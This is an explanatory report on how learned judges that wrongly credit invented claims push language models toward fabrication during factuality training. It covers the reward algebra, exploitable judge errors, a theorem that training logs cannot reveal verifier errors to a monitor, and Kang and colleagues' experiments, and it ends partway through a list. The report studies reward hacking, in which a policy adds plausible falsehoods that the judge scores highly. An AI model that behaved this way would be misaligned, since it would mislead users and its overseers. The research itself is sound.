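# Reward-model hallucinations in reinforcement learning for factuality

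## How a learned judge trains a model for factuality

Large language models fluently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination, most often on subjects that their training text barely covers. One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model write answers, scores each answer for accuracy, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot check answers fast enough for this training, so a second model usually scores them. The second model also has gaps in its knowledge, and when it gives high scores to invented details, the first model learns to invent them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, described these mistaken scores as reward-model hallucinations and found that they weaken factuality training.

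### The training loop

Reinforcement learning comes late in a chatbot's training. The model first learns most of what it knows through pretraining on a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers then teaches it to respond to a question instead of continuing the text. In reinforcement learning, unlike the earlier stages, the model writes its own answers and learns from a score for each whole answer.

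Suppose a user asks for a biography of Ilse Varnholt, an invented Danish botanist with three or four web pages about her. This is an unfamiliar input, one that needs knowledge the pretrained model does not have. The policy (the usual name for the language model in training) writes several drafts, which differ because it draws each word at random from a probability distribution. One draft gives a birth year and a university post, while another stops after two sentences. A judge then scores each draft, and the facts about Varnholt can affect training only through these scores. The judge may be a reward model, which is trained to predict a score for a prompt and a response, a language model with grading instructions in its prompt, or a pipeline that checks claims against documents. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make drafts like the higher-scoring ones more probable,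 and the process repeats with another prompt.

In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy, r(x, y) is the judge's score, and E is the average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of π_ref, the model at the start of training. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves the optimiser less free to raise the reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports factuality runs with a β of 0.001 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.003 for one with 4 billion. The KL penalty limits every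 kind of drift, whether it makes responses more or less accurate. If the starting model gave a false birth year and the correct one equal probability, raising either probability by the same amount would incur the same penalty.

Two algorithms recur in this literature. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Kang and colleagues used. PPO trains a network called the critic to predict a response's score, then raises the probability of responses that score above the prediction and lowers the probability of those that score below it. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can change those probabilities.

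Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their scores, instead of using a critic. It subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses above the mean more probable and responses below it less probable, with the same kind of clipping as in proximal policy optimisation.

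So in GRPO, only score differences within a group affect the update. If a judge overrated every Varnholt biography by ten points, the update would be the same, but overrating only the drafts with an invented university post changes which drafts training reinforces.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A biography usually mixes true and false statements, often within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found such a mixture in 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote for their test. Their method therefore breaks a response into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and checks every one against a chosen source, which in their main experiments was Wikipedia. The result is the response's factual precision, the share of its checkable claims that the evidence supports:

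factual precision = supported claims ÷ all checkable claims

Many papers report the complement, one minus factual precision, as the hallucination rate.

Min and colleagues paid annotators to apply the method to biographies of 183 people. Factual precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people appeared less often in the training text. Varnholt belongs at the rare end of that range, where precision was lowest. Precision also dropped towards the end of each biography, probably because the most common facts come first and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

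FActScore assumes that every statement can be verified, which suits biographies but not answers full of advice, opinion or metaphor. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims about events and states that outside sources could confirm. It uses each claim as a Google query, and a language model labels the claim supported or unsupported based on up to ten search results. When annotators checked 320 claims against their search results, they marked 55% as supported, under 3% as contradicted and about 42% as inconclusive. Most of the unsupported claims were therefore ones that the evidence didn't settle, and some of those will have been true.

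Precision alone is a weak target because a model can reach 100% with one safe sentence. VeriScore therefore combines it with a recall term, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims that models produce on that kind of task. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, if K is 16 and an answer makes ten claims, eight of them supported, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and the score is about 0.62. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its primary measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

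### A reward of +2 and −3

For training, Kang and colleagues turned the claim counts into a sum. Every correct fact earns 2 points and every incorrect fact costs 3. Take this draft about Varnholt:

*Ilse Varnholt was a Danish botanist, born in 1891. She catalogued the mosses of the Faroe Islands, taught at the University of Copenhagen and died in Odense.*

Let the record show that she was born in 1887 and never held a university post, and that the rest is right.

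| Claim | Correct? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| She was Danish | Yes | +2 |
| She was a botanist | Yes | +2 |
| She was born in 1891 | No | −3 |
| She catalogued the mosses of the Faroe Islands | Yes | +2 |
| She taught at the University of Copenhagen | No | −3 |
| She died in Odense | Yes | +2 |
| **Total** | 4 of 6 | **+2** |

Factual precision is 67%. If the policy leaves out the two false claims, the total rises from 2 to 8. An answer of "I don't know" contains no claims and scores 0, which is higher than the −4 for a draft with one correct fact and two wrong ones. The policy therefore scores better by withholding a claim or a whole answer than by making a bad guess.

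A correct claim earns 2 points and an incorrect one loses 3, so a claim that is correct with probability p adds 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average. This is positive only when p exceeds 0.6, so under an accurate judge the policy does best by stating claims that are more than 60% likely to be true and omitting the rest. Summing the points also rewards each additional true detail, which precision does not.

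### Why the judge is a learned model

Running the claim checker on every biography that the policy writes during training would be too expensive with human annotators and too slow with automated ones. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for a human check of one biography, which contained 26 to 41 facts. Automated checking avoids that expense but takes many steps. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, for which VeriScore makes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls. These roughly 60 calls take about 100 seconds per response, so scoring 100,000 training responses one after another would take almost four months.

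Kang and colleagues judged FActScore too slow and expensive to supply rewards during reinforcement learning. Instead, they used it once, in advance, to label a limited set of responses, and then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to predict the label from the prompt and the response. This saves time and money because training a reward model requires far fewer labelled responses than the number that must be scored during reinforcement learning.

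FActScore retrieves a page about Varnholt before checking her birth year, while the reward model relies only on information stored in its parameters during pretraining. In this set-up, the reward model and the policy were both built from Llama 2 7B, so if the policy lacked information about a person, the reward model probably did too. The training labels also contain errors because an automated checker produced them. Min and colleagues observed that when ChatGPT did the checking, most of its mistakes were marking unsupported facts as supported.

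Later work made live checking fast enough to be practical. Rajendhran and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all claims in a single call. It ran 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) kept the separate steps but ran them in parallel, cutting the time per response from 2 minutes to under 5 seconds. Chen, Asai and colleagues fetched documents for each prompt before training began and had a model compare the whole response with them in one pass. Developers who still use a learned reward model for factuality do so to save money or effort, or because no suitable documents exist.

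### When the judge lacks the knowledge

Training uses the proxy reward, which is the score the judge gives. The score it ought to use is the true reward, which a judge without errors would give, so the draft in the table has a true reward of 2.

A reward-model hallucination is a wrong score for content that the reward model lacks the knowledge to assess. For example, the policy hallucinates when it writes the false birth year in the draft about Varnholt. The reward model, which has no information about Varnholt, then hallucinates by scoring that birth year as though it were right, and gives the draft 12 points.

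A false acceptance occurs when the judge credits a false claim or a wrong answer. *Example: the invented post in Copenhagen earns +2.*

A false rejection occurs when the judge penalises a true claim or a right answer. *Example: the Faroese mosses, which Varnholt did catalogue, cost 3 points.*

In this scheme, each false claim the judge accepts raises the score by 5 points, because it earns +2 instead of −3. If the judge accepts both false claims in the draft, the draft's proxy reward is 12, while the version without them still gets 8. This reverses the ranking, so the update favours the draft with the false claims. If the judge wrongly rejects the true claim about the mosses, the score drops by 5 points, and the model learns to leave out a true detail.

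A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge can rate factual precision too high or too low. Min and colleagues recorded both errors while looking for a cheaper substitute for their human annotators. They gave a language model one atomic fact at a time, without documents, and had it answer true or false. ChatGPT put the factual precision of its own biographies at 90.1%, while the annotators put it at 58.3%. With retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 65.1%. A smaller model based on LLaMA 7B put the precision of the PerplexityAI biographies at 36.8%, while the annotators put it at 71.5%. Retrieved passages raised that model's estimate to 71.6%. The claims were the same with and without the passages, so missing knowledge accounts for most of the error in both cases.

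A judge may also accept a false claim because a search returned a page about a different Varnholt, or because a checker misread the right page. These errors harm training in the same way, but the term reward-model hallucination does not cover them.

### When the training labels were never about truth

Some judges give high scores to false biographies because they were trained to predict human preferences, rather than because they lack knowledge. The most common reward model in chatbot training is a general preference model, which learns to predict which of two responses to the same prompt annotators will pick as better. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The model learns to reward accuracy only to the extent that annotators notice errors and mark them down, and few annotators will look up details such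 as a Danish botanist's date of birth.

Such a preference model may well score the longer, richer Varnholt draft higher, and may be correctly predicting its annotators' choices. Its score is a poor proxy for factuality, but it would be inaccurate to call it a hallucination. We can tell the cases apart by imagining that the judge's input includes a reliable encyclopedia entry on Varnholt. A factuality judge that had lacked the information should now lower its score, while a preference model might not, because its labels did little to teach it to connect the entry with the score.

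A prompted language model's instructions determine which fault it can have. Chen, Asai and colleagues included a baseline in which a language model rates overall quality from 0 to 10, and accuracy is only part of quality. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rejected an unaided language model as a judge of long-form factuality because it hallucinates too. They still used one in their reward to decide whether the new response is better than a reference model's, while VeriScore counts the supported claims. The repair depends on the fault. Documents can help a factuality judge that knows nothing about Varnholt, as can training labels that teach it to give unfamiliar content low scores, but a preference model first needs labels about accuracy.

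## What theory predicts when a judge accepts false claims

A judge's mistakes change which claims are worth making. The next two subsections use simple algebra to work out the size of this change under Kang and colleagues' scheme of +2 and −3. The algebra is this report's own, based on their point values. It shows which claims maximise the reward, but a training run may stop short of that optimum.

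### When adding a claim pays

If the judge is accurate, adding a claim increases the expected reward when the claim's probability of being true is above 0.6. If the judge can make mistakes, the same threshold applies to A, the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and adding the claim changes the reward by 5A − 3 points on average. Whether the claim is true affects the expected reward only through its effect on A.

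Let p be the chance that the claim is true, a the false-acceptance rate (the share of false claims that the judge credits) and b the false-rejection rate (the share of true claims that it penalises). Then

A = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Requiring A to exceed 0.6 and solving for p gives, as long as a + b is below 1,

p > (0.6 − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

| False-acceptance rate a | False-rejection rate b | A claim pays if its chance of being true is above |
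|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

Under an accurate judge, a guess at Varnholt's birth year with a 50% chance of being right is worth −0.5 points on average. A judge that accepts 30% of false claims will accept the guess 65% of the time, which raises its average value to +0.25. Such guesses therefore raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward on average.

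When the judge accepts 60% of false claims (a = 0.6), a claim that is certain to be false earns an average proxy reward of zero, and at higher rates it earns a positive reward. At a = 0.7, each invented detail gains 0.5 points of proxy reward on average and loses 3 points of true reward. Only the length of the response limits the total, so ten invented details would gain an average of 5 points of proxy reward and lose 30 points of true reward.

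False acceptance rewards fabrication, whereas false rejection discourages the policy from including true details. When the false-rejection rate b is 0.2, the policy does better by omitting a detail that it has a 70% chance of getting right, although stating it would be worth half a point under an accurate judge. Once b reaches 0.4, even a claim that is certainly true no longer earns any reward.

In the last row of the table, error rates of 0.3 and 0.2 cancel exactly at the threshold, so the policy's best choices are the same as under a perfect judge, although the reward for choosing well is half as large. But these rates are averages, and a judge could reach them by accepting most invented claims about obscure botanists and rejecting many true details about someone else. Training would then favour inventing details about the botanists and omitting true ones about the other person.

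A developer could raise the penalty for rejected claims. If it were 8 points instead of 3, a claim would need an 80% chance of acceptance to be worth making. With a = 0.6, the policy would then gain only from claims more than 50% likely to be true, whereas with the 3-point penalty it gained from any claim. But where the judge is accurate, the policy would also withhold every claim it is less than 80% sure of.

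The calculation makes two simplifications. It treats the reward as a sum of separate verdicts, whereas Kang and colleagues' reward model predicts one total for the whole response. It also holds a and b fixed, although a judge probably accepts a plausible falsehood more often than an absurd one. The second simplification understates the problem, because the policy can favor plausible falsehoods.

### Why comparing drafts removes one kind of error and keeps another

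Much of the theory of imperfect judges concerns a simpler reward, which is 1 for an answer marked right and 0 for an answer marked wrong. For that case Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove that

E[proxy | true] = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true

In the formula, "true" is the true reward, FP is the false-acceptance rate for whole answers and FN is the false-rejection rate. The formula assumes that each rate is constant across prompts and responses, and that the judge's errors are independent of what the policy samples, given whether the answer is right. If FP is 0.3 and FN is 0.2, wrong answers score 0.3 on average and right ones score 0.8. Right answers still score higher, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5.

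The judge's false-positive rate, FP, adds the same constant to every answer's expected score, so it cancels when group relative policy optimisation subtracts the group's mean. This leaves the difference between the answer's true score and the group's mean true score, multiplied by 1 − FP − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate. Statisticians call this multiplier Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models the resulting training and finds that the sign of J determines the outcome. The share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero when J is positive, drifts when J is zero and grows when J is negative. A small positive J slows training without changing where it ends.

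This result has two limits. First, the policy must sometimes produce a right answer, because the update can only amplify what it samples. The policy can't learn a fact about Varnholt that it never writes, whatever the reward. Second, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the full recovery holds only without a KL penalty. With one, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J.

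The cancellation breaks down when the reward is a sum over claims. Consider a draft with n claims, k of them true. Its expected proxy reward is

n(5a − 3) + 5(1 − a − b)k

The term n(5a − 3) replaces the constant FP, but it grows with the number of claims, which the policy controls. An omitted claim scores zero, whereas the judge may credit a false claim that the policy states. Subtracting the group mean removes the term only if every draft makes the same number of claims.

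Suppose one draft about Varnholt contains four true claims and a second contains the same four plus three invented ones. An accurate judge scores them 8 and −1. If the judge has a false-acceptance rate of 0.7 and never rejects a true claim, the expected scores are 8 and 9.5. The group mean is 8.75, so the update favours the second draft. J is 0.3 in this example, which is high enough for training to succeed when the judge marks whole answers, but here training rewards the policy for inventing claims.

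Abstention causes the same problem for a right-or-wrong reward. If "I don't know" always scores 0, only attempted answers receive the constant FP, so even a hopeless guess scores FP on average, which is more than abstaining scores. The formula protects training when the policy has to choose between right and wrong answers, but in factuality training the policy also has to choose whether to answer at all.

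### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Cai and colleagues' formula assumes that the judge occasionally errs at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if it also depends on the prompt or the response, for example when a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain word. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but it cannot learn to cause random ones.

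Gupta and Joshi define an exploitable error as a systematic false acceptance that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if a judge accepts any university post that a draft attributes to a botanist, the policy can learn to add a post to every botanist's biography. A judge that rejects answers written in a particular format also makes a systematic error, but the policy gains nothing by triggering it and can learn to avoid the format.

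Egashira and colleagues identify two properties of a trigger that largely determine the damage: how often the starting model already produces it, and its conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of responses that contain it, measured against other responses to the same prompt. In their arithmetic experiments, with artificial errors built into the judge, performance collapsed when the judge rewarded a common trigger that went with worse answers, and stalled below its potential when the common trigger went with better answers.

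A fact judge's errors on obscure claims are likely to be systematic. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, so its mistakes depend on the information it has and on how the text reads. If it has no information about Varnholt, it can only score the claim by how plausible it sounds for a Danish botanist of that period, and a post at the University of Copenhagen sounds plausible.

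The policy can also produce these errors without stumbling on a strange phrase, because language models already invent plausible details about obscure people. If the policy and the reward model were trained from the same pretrained model, as in Kang and colleagues' set-up, they are likely to assign high probability to the same details. Invented details also lower the true reward, so their conditional advantage is negative. Errors that are both easy to produce and negative in conditional advantage are the bad combination by Egashira and colleagues' two measures, although their judge gave the maximum reward to any response with the trigger, while a fact judge would add only a few points.

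The argument fails if the judge rejects most of what it does not recognise. False acceptance would then be rare on obscure subjects, and training would teach the policy to omit claims instead. The argument also fails if the starting model already abstains on those subjects and so rarely invents claims about them. Finally, it may fail if the judge's errors are scattered, such as accepting 1891 as a birth year and rejecting 1892 for no reason that carries over to another person. The policy would then have no pattern to learn, and the errors would act much like random ones. Gupta and Joshi mention a related case from the arithmetic experiments, in which the policy did not exploit a false acceptance that occurred only half the time.

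When the reward is a sum over claims, a judge that accepts false claims at random still lowers the threshold for including a guess, because that threshold depends on the rate a and not on any pattern in the errors. A pattern makes the problem worse because the policy can raise a by selecting the kinds of claim that the judge accepts most readily.

### When the score rises and accuracy falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study how false acceptances affect training. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check marks each answer right or wrong. They assume that the judge stays fixed and accepts every right answer, and replace sampled updates with continuous, exact gradient ascent on the average score.

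Let P be the probability that the judge accepts an answer and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The policy is then right with probability P(1 − q), while the reward it climbs is P alone. If P rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the score improves by a fifth and the probability of a right answer falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Moya and colleagues prove that training produces such a stretch exactly when, at some moment,

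P × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of P)

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the judge accepts more answers overall.

They then show what makes q grow. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in parameter space that make right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more probable. The share of accepted errors grows if and only if

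(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so with the directions held fixed, a larger share contributes more to further growth. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. This could happen with a judge that rejects vague biographies. The model learns to be specific, which makes accurate details more probable but could raise the probability of invented details even more.

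Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from the training logs alone whether a judge is accepting false claims. Training with the same judge can produce identical prompts, answers and scores whether everything the judge accepts is true or some of it is false, so no monitor limited to that record can distinguish the two cases. No correction based only on the record, including a penalty on how far the policy moves, can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers.

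The theorem rules out finding the judge's errors by watching the reward curve more closely. But its proof concerns guarantees that hold no matter which of the judge's verdicts are correct. A developer often knows something that the record does not contain, such as that models usually get specific details about obscure people wrong. The theorem does not rule out using that knowledge to train a reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar content.

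With extra information the outlook improves. Moya and colleagues let an auditor reveal whether some of the accepted answers are right, and then add a correction that makes the known errors less probable. They first remove any part of the correction that would alter the growth of P. Since P is made up of right answers and accepted errors, whatever probability the correction takes from the errors goes to right answers. If the correction is strong enough throughout training, the share of accepted errors obeys

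q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D ÷ 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

where λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. With no such pressure the errors die away exponentially. With some pressure a residue can remain, and a stronger correction makes the bound on it smaller.

The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every error the policy makes that the judge accepts, although partial auditing also worked in a small language-model experiment. Auditing biographies would mean checking accepted claims against documents, which is the work a learned reward model was meant to avoid.

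The assumption that the judge accepts every right answer fits fact-checking poorly, because a judge that lacks knowledge both accepts false claims and rejects true ones. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that when the judge rejects true claims, total accuracy can fall even while accepted errors become rarer. Their smooth gradient also leaves out the group comparison used in practice. Gupta and Joshi name a theory of exploitable errors under group-based updates as the largest gap in the field, and the work of Moya and colleagues fills only part of it.

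### A policy that cannot separate fluency from truth

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) attributes hallucination to the learner's assumptions as well as to the judge. It borrows a model from economic theory in which an agent acts sensibly on beliefs that cannot match reality. The agent chooses between a truthful response and a fluent falsehood. A reward model approves the truthful response with probability p_T and the false one with probability p_F. If the agent could learn these two probabilities separately, it would choose the truthful response whenever p_T is greater than p_F.

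Xu and colleagues' agent cannot do so, because it has only one number, θ, to describe the world. It believes that falsehood wins approval with probability θ and truth with probability 1 − θ, as though fluency and accuracy were opposite ends of one scale. If it gives the false response a fraction f of the time, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = f · p_F + (1 − f)(1 − p_T)

It states the falsehood when θ is above 0.5 and the truth when θ is below 0.5.

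Truth is the only stable outcome if and only if p_T > 0.5 > p_F, where p_T and p_F are the reward model's approval rates for truthful and false responses. Approving truthful responses more often than false ones is not enough. If the reward model approves 80% of truthful responses and 60% of false ones, an agent that starts with falsehoods 80% of the time arrives at θ = 0.52, learns that fluency is rewarded, and ends up producing only falsehoods. An agent that starts with falsehoods less than 75% of the time ends up truthful. When both approval rates are below 0.5, the agent switches back and forth between truth and falsehood because the reward model rejects most responses of either kind.

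p_F is the judge's false-acceptance rate and p_T is one minus its false-rejection rate, so Xu and colleagues' condition for truth to be the only stable outcome is that both error rates stay below 0.5. Rad and colleagues' condition is looser and requires only that the two rates sum to less than 1. A judge with a false-acceptance rate of 0.55 and a false-rejection rate of 0.1 meets the looser condition but not the stricter one. If an accepted claim earns +2 and a rejected claim earns −3, a model scored by this judge would gain on average from stating any claim with more than a 14% chance of being true.

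How much weight the result deserves depends on whether real training fits a belief like the single number θ. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models match the predicted regions. But the training algorithms used for factuality do not fit such a belief. Group relative policy optimisation compares the scores of sampled responses directly. If a group contains both truthful and false drafts, the drafts with the higher average score gain probability, as they would for the agent that learns both rates. *Epistemic Traps* is therefore stronger evidence that falsehood can persist in a learner that confuses fluency with truth than that a flawed reward model alone makes it persist.

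### What a KL penalty can prevent

Developers commonly use the KL penalty to limit the harm from reward errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study when this can succeed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and find that the penalty's success depends on how often extreme errors occur.

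A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the starting model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, for any target average reward there is a policy that reaches it with a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as we like. The policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produces a response with an enormous score.

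Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred gains at least 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that produces scores above 100,000 one time in ten thousand also gains at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.002. If the chance is instead e^(−t), a light tail, both strategies require a KL divergence of about 10. When the huge scores come from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's true reward ends up no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they do not show that training finds them.

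Relaxing the penalty provably lets the true reward grow without bound if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

Catastrophic failure of the first kind looks unlikely in factuality training. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents it, and a biography with 40 claims cannot score above 80 when each claim adds +2 or −3. A learned reward model has no such strict limit, but the two general preference models they tested appeared light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of more than 13.

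Factuality training has difficulty meeting the independence assumption. A false acceptance adds 5 points and can only happen to a false claim, so upward errors go to the responses that deserve less. Even moderate errors are enough to cause over-optimisation if they favour the wrong responses. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found over-optimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

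A model can exploit the judge's errors without moving far from where it started. Suppose the starting model adds an invented university post to half of its biographies of botanists, and the judge's false-acceptance rate is 0.7. Raising that share to 90% gains 0.2 points per biography at a KL divergence of about 0.37. With β at 0.001, the value Chen, Asai and colleagues used for their larger model, the penalty would be less than 0.0004 points, although their reward had a different scale. β would have to be above 0.54 to cancel the gain, and a penalty that large would also cancel a 0.2-point gain from learning to leave inventions out.

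## The direct experiment on reward-model hallucinations

The theory leaves open whether a judge accepts or rejects claims it has no information about. Kang and colleagues found that this depends largely on the labels in the judge's own training data. They then trained policies with two reward models, one that tended to accept unfamiliar claims and one that tended to reject them, and counted the true and false claims each policy produced. The work appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025. Both versions report the same main experiments, but only the preprint includes the table of overall results.

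### Falling back on a blind guess

Fine-tuning gives a model many examples and adjusts it to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it does on them. When an example is familiar, the pretrained model already associates the question with something like the right answer, and training only has to bring that association out. An unfamiliar example offers no such association. The model can still reduce its total loss on the unfamiliar examples by treating them all alike and giving whichever response does best on average. Kang and colleagues call this response an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

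P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, L is the loss, and sᵢ is the supervision for example i. P is the same for every prompt. They hypothesize that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and defaults to it whenever it later receives an unfamiliar query.

What a model guesses on unfamiliar inputs depends on how it was trained. After supervised fine-tuning, its guesses follow the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar training examples. After reinforcement learning, it gives the response that earns the most reward on average on unfamiliar questions. A reward model's guesses follow the mix of scores attached to its unfamiliar training examples, so one trained mostly on true claims about obscure people will tend to score new claims about such people as true.

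The idea grew out of earlier work on neural networks in general. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the models' predictions moved towards a constant, often close to the constant that would minimise training loss. In one set-up, the network predicted the reward for choosing each label, which was +1 if the label was right and −4 if it was wrong. Abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common labels, the best constant prediction for any label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is lower than the reward for abstaining, so a network that falls back on this constant will abstain.

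Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depends mainly on terms that the network adds regardless of the input. This constant output reflected the whole training set in those networks, but Kang and colleagues argue in the preprint that in a fine-tuned language model it reflects only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

The 2023 paper also reports exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are constructed to fool the network. Adversarial inputs matter here because reinforcement learning searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. A reward model may default to low scores for typical unfamiliar text and still give high scores to the particular responses that an optimiser finds.

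### Tests with short answers

To test the hypothesis, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, which has exam questions with four options, and TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with short free answers. They measured familiarity by giving the pretrained model a few worked examples followed by the question. They counted an MMLU question as unfamiliar if the model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%, and a TriviaQA question as unfamiliar if more than six of 12 sampled answers were wrong.

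The supervised tests changed only the answers attached to training examples. In one MMLU model's training data, the letters A to D appeared equally often as answers. In another's, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models' predictions favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

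On TriviaQA, a model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. Kang and colleagues trained another model on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but attached them to random questions, and its behaviour did not change with familiarity. So the first model's result depended on attaching the abstentions to questions it could not answer, rather than on the number of abstentions.

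The reinforcement learning tests gave the policy the choice of answering or abstaining. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, while abstaining cost 3 points in one run and nothing in the other. On MMLU a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

Random guessing earns more reward on average than abstaining when the reward for abstaining is −3, and less when it is 0. So as questions became less familiar, the policy trained with the −3 reward increasingly guessed at random, while the one trained with the 0 reward increasingly abstained. The MMLU policies started from a model trained to abstain half the time, with no KL penalty to keep them close to it.

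Guessing has a much smaller advantage on TriviaQA. A free answer with a 2% chance of being right earns −2.9 points on average, only 0.1 more than the −3 for abstaining. The policy learned to guess there too. The conference version repeats the supervised and reinforcement learning tests on TriviaQA with Mistral 7B, another small open model, and finds the same pattern.

In the last of these tests, Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. For both models, half of the familiar training examples had correct answers. The unfamiliar examples all had correct answers for the first model and incorrect answers for the second. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's scores moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the answer was correct.

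In the TriviaQA version, the reward model could have picked up differences in style, because the right answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from Llama 2 7B or GPT-2. The result was the same on MMLU, where every answer is a single letter and there is no style to detect.

At the extreme, the first reward model has a false-acceptance rate of 1 and a false-rejection rate of 0, and the second has the reverse. Youden's index is zero for both, so neither distinguishes correct claims from incorrect ones on unfamiliar questions. They would still have opposite effects if the reward were summed over claims, because the first would add 2 points for every invented detail and the second would subtract 3.

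Most real training sets will fall between these extremes. Suppose that a share f of the unfamiliar claims in a reward model's training data is true, and that the reward model assigns every new unfamiliar claim a probability f of being true. If it computes the score from that probability, each of these claims earns 5f − 3 points. When f is 0.7, any birth year the policy gives for Ilse Varnholt earns half a point, and when f is 0.3, any birth year loses 1.5 points, including the correct one.

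### A recipe for low scores on unfamiliar claims

Kang and colleagues reason that overestimated rewards do more damage than underestimated ones when the aim is to reduce inaccuracies, because overestimates reinforce false statements, while underestimates only lead the policy to leave out true details.

In the preprint, Kang and colleagues trace this reasoning to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. They cite a 2020 paper on a method called conservative Q-learning and a tutorial from the same year for the finding that overestimated rewards are a common failure in offline learning. Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine co-wrote both of these works and the reward-model paper. The conference version omits the comparison to offline reinforcement learning.

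Factuality training closely resembles offline reinforcement learning. An offline agent has to estimate the value of actions that its dataset barely covers. Because it chooses the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. In factuality training, the labelled responses are the fixed dataset. The policy keeps writing new responses, but nobody checks them, so the reward model's mistaken high scores are never corrected.

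A conservative reward model gives low scores to unfamiliar inputs. To build one, Kang and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the task, or prompt it with a few examples.
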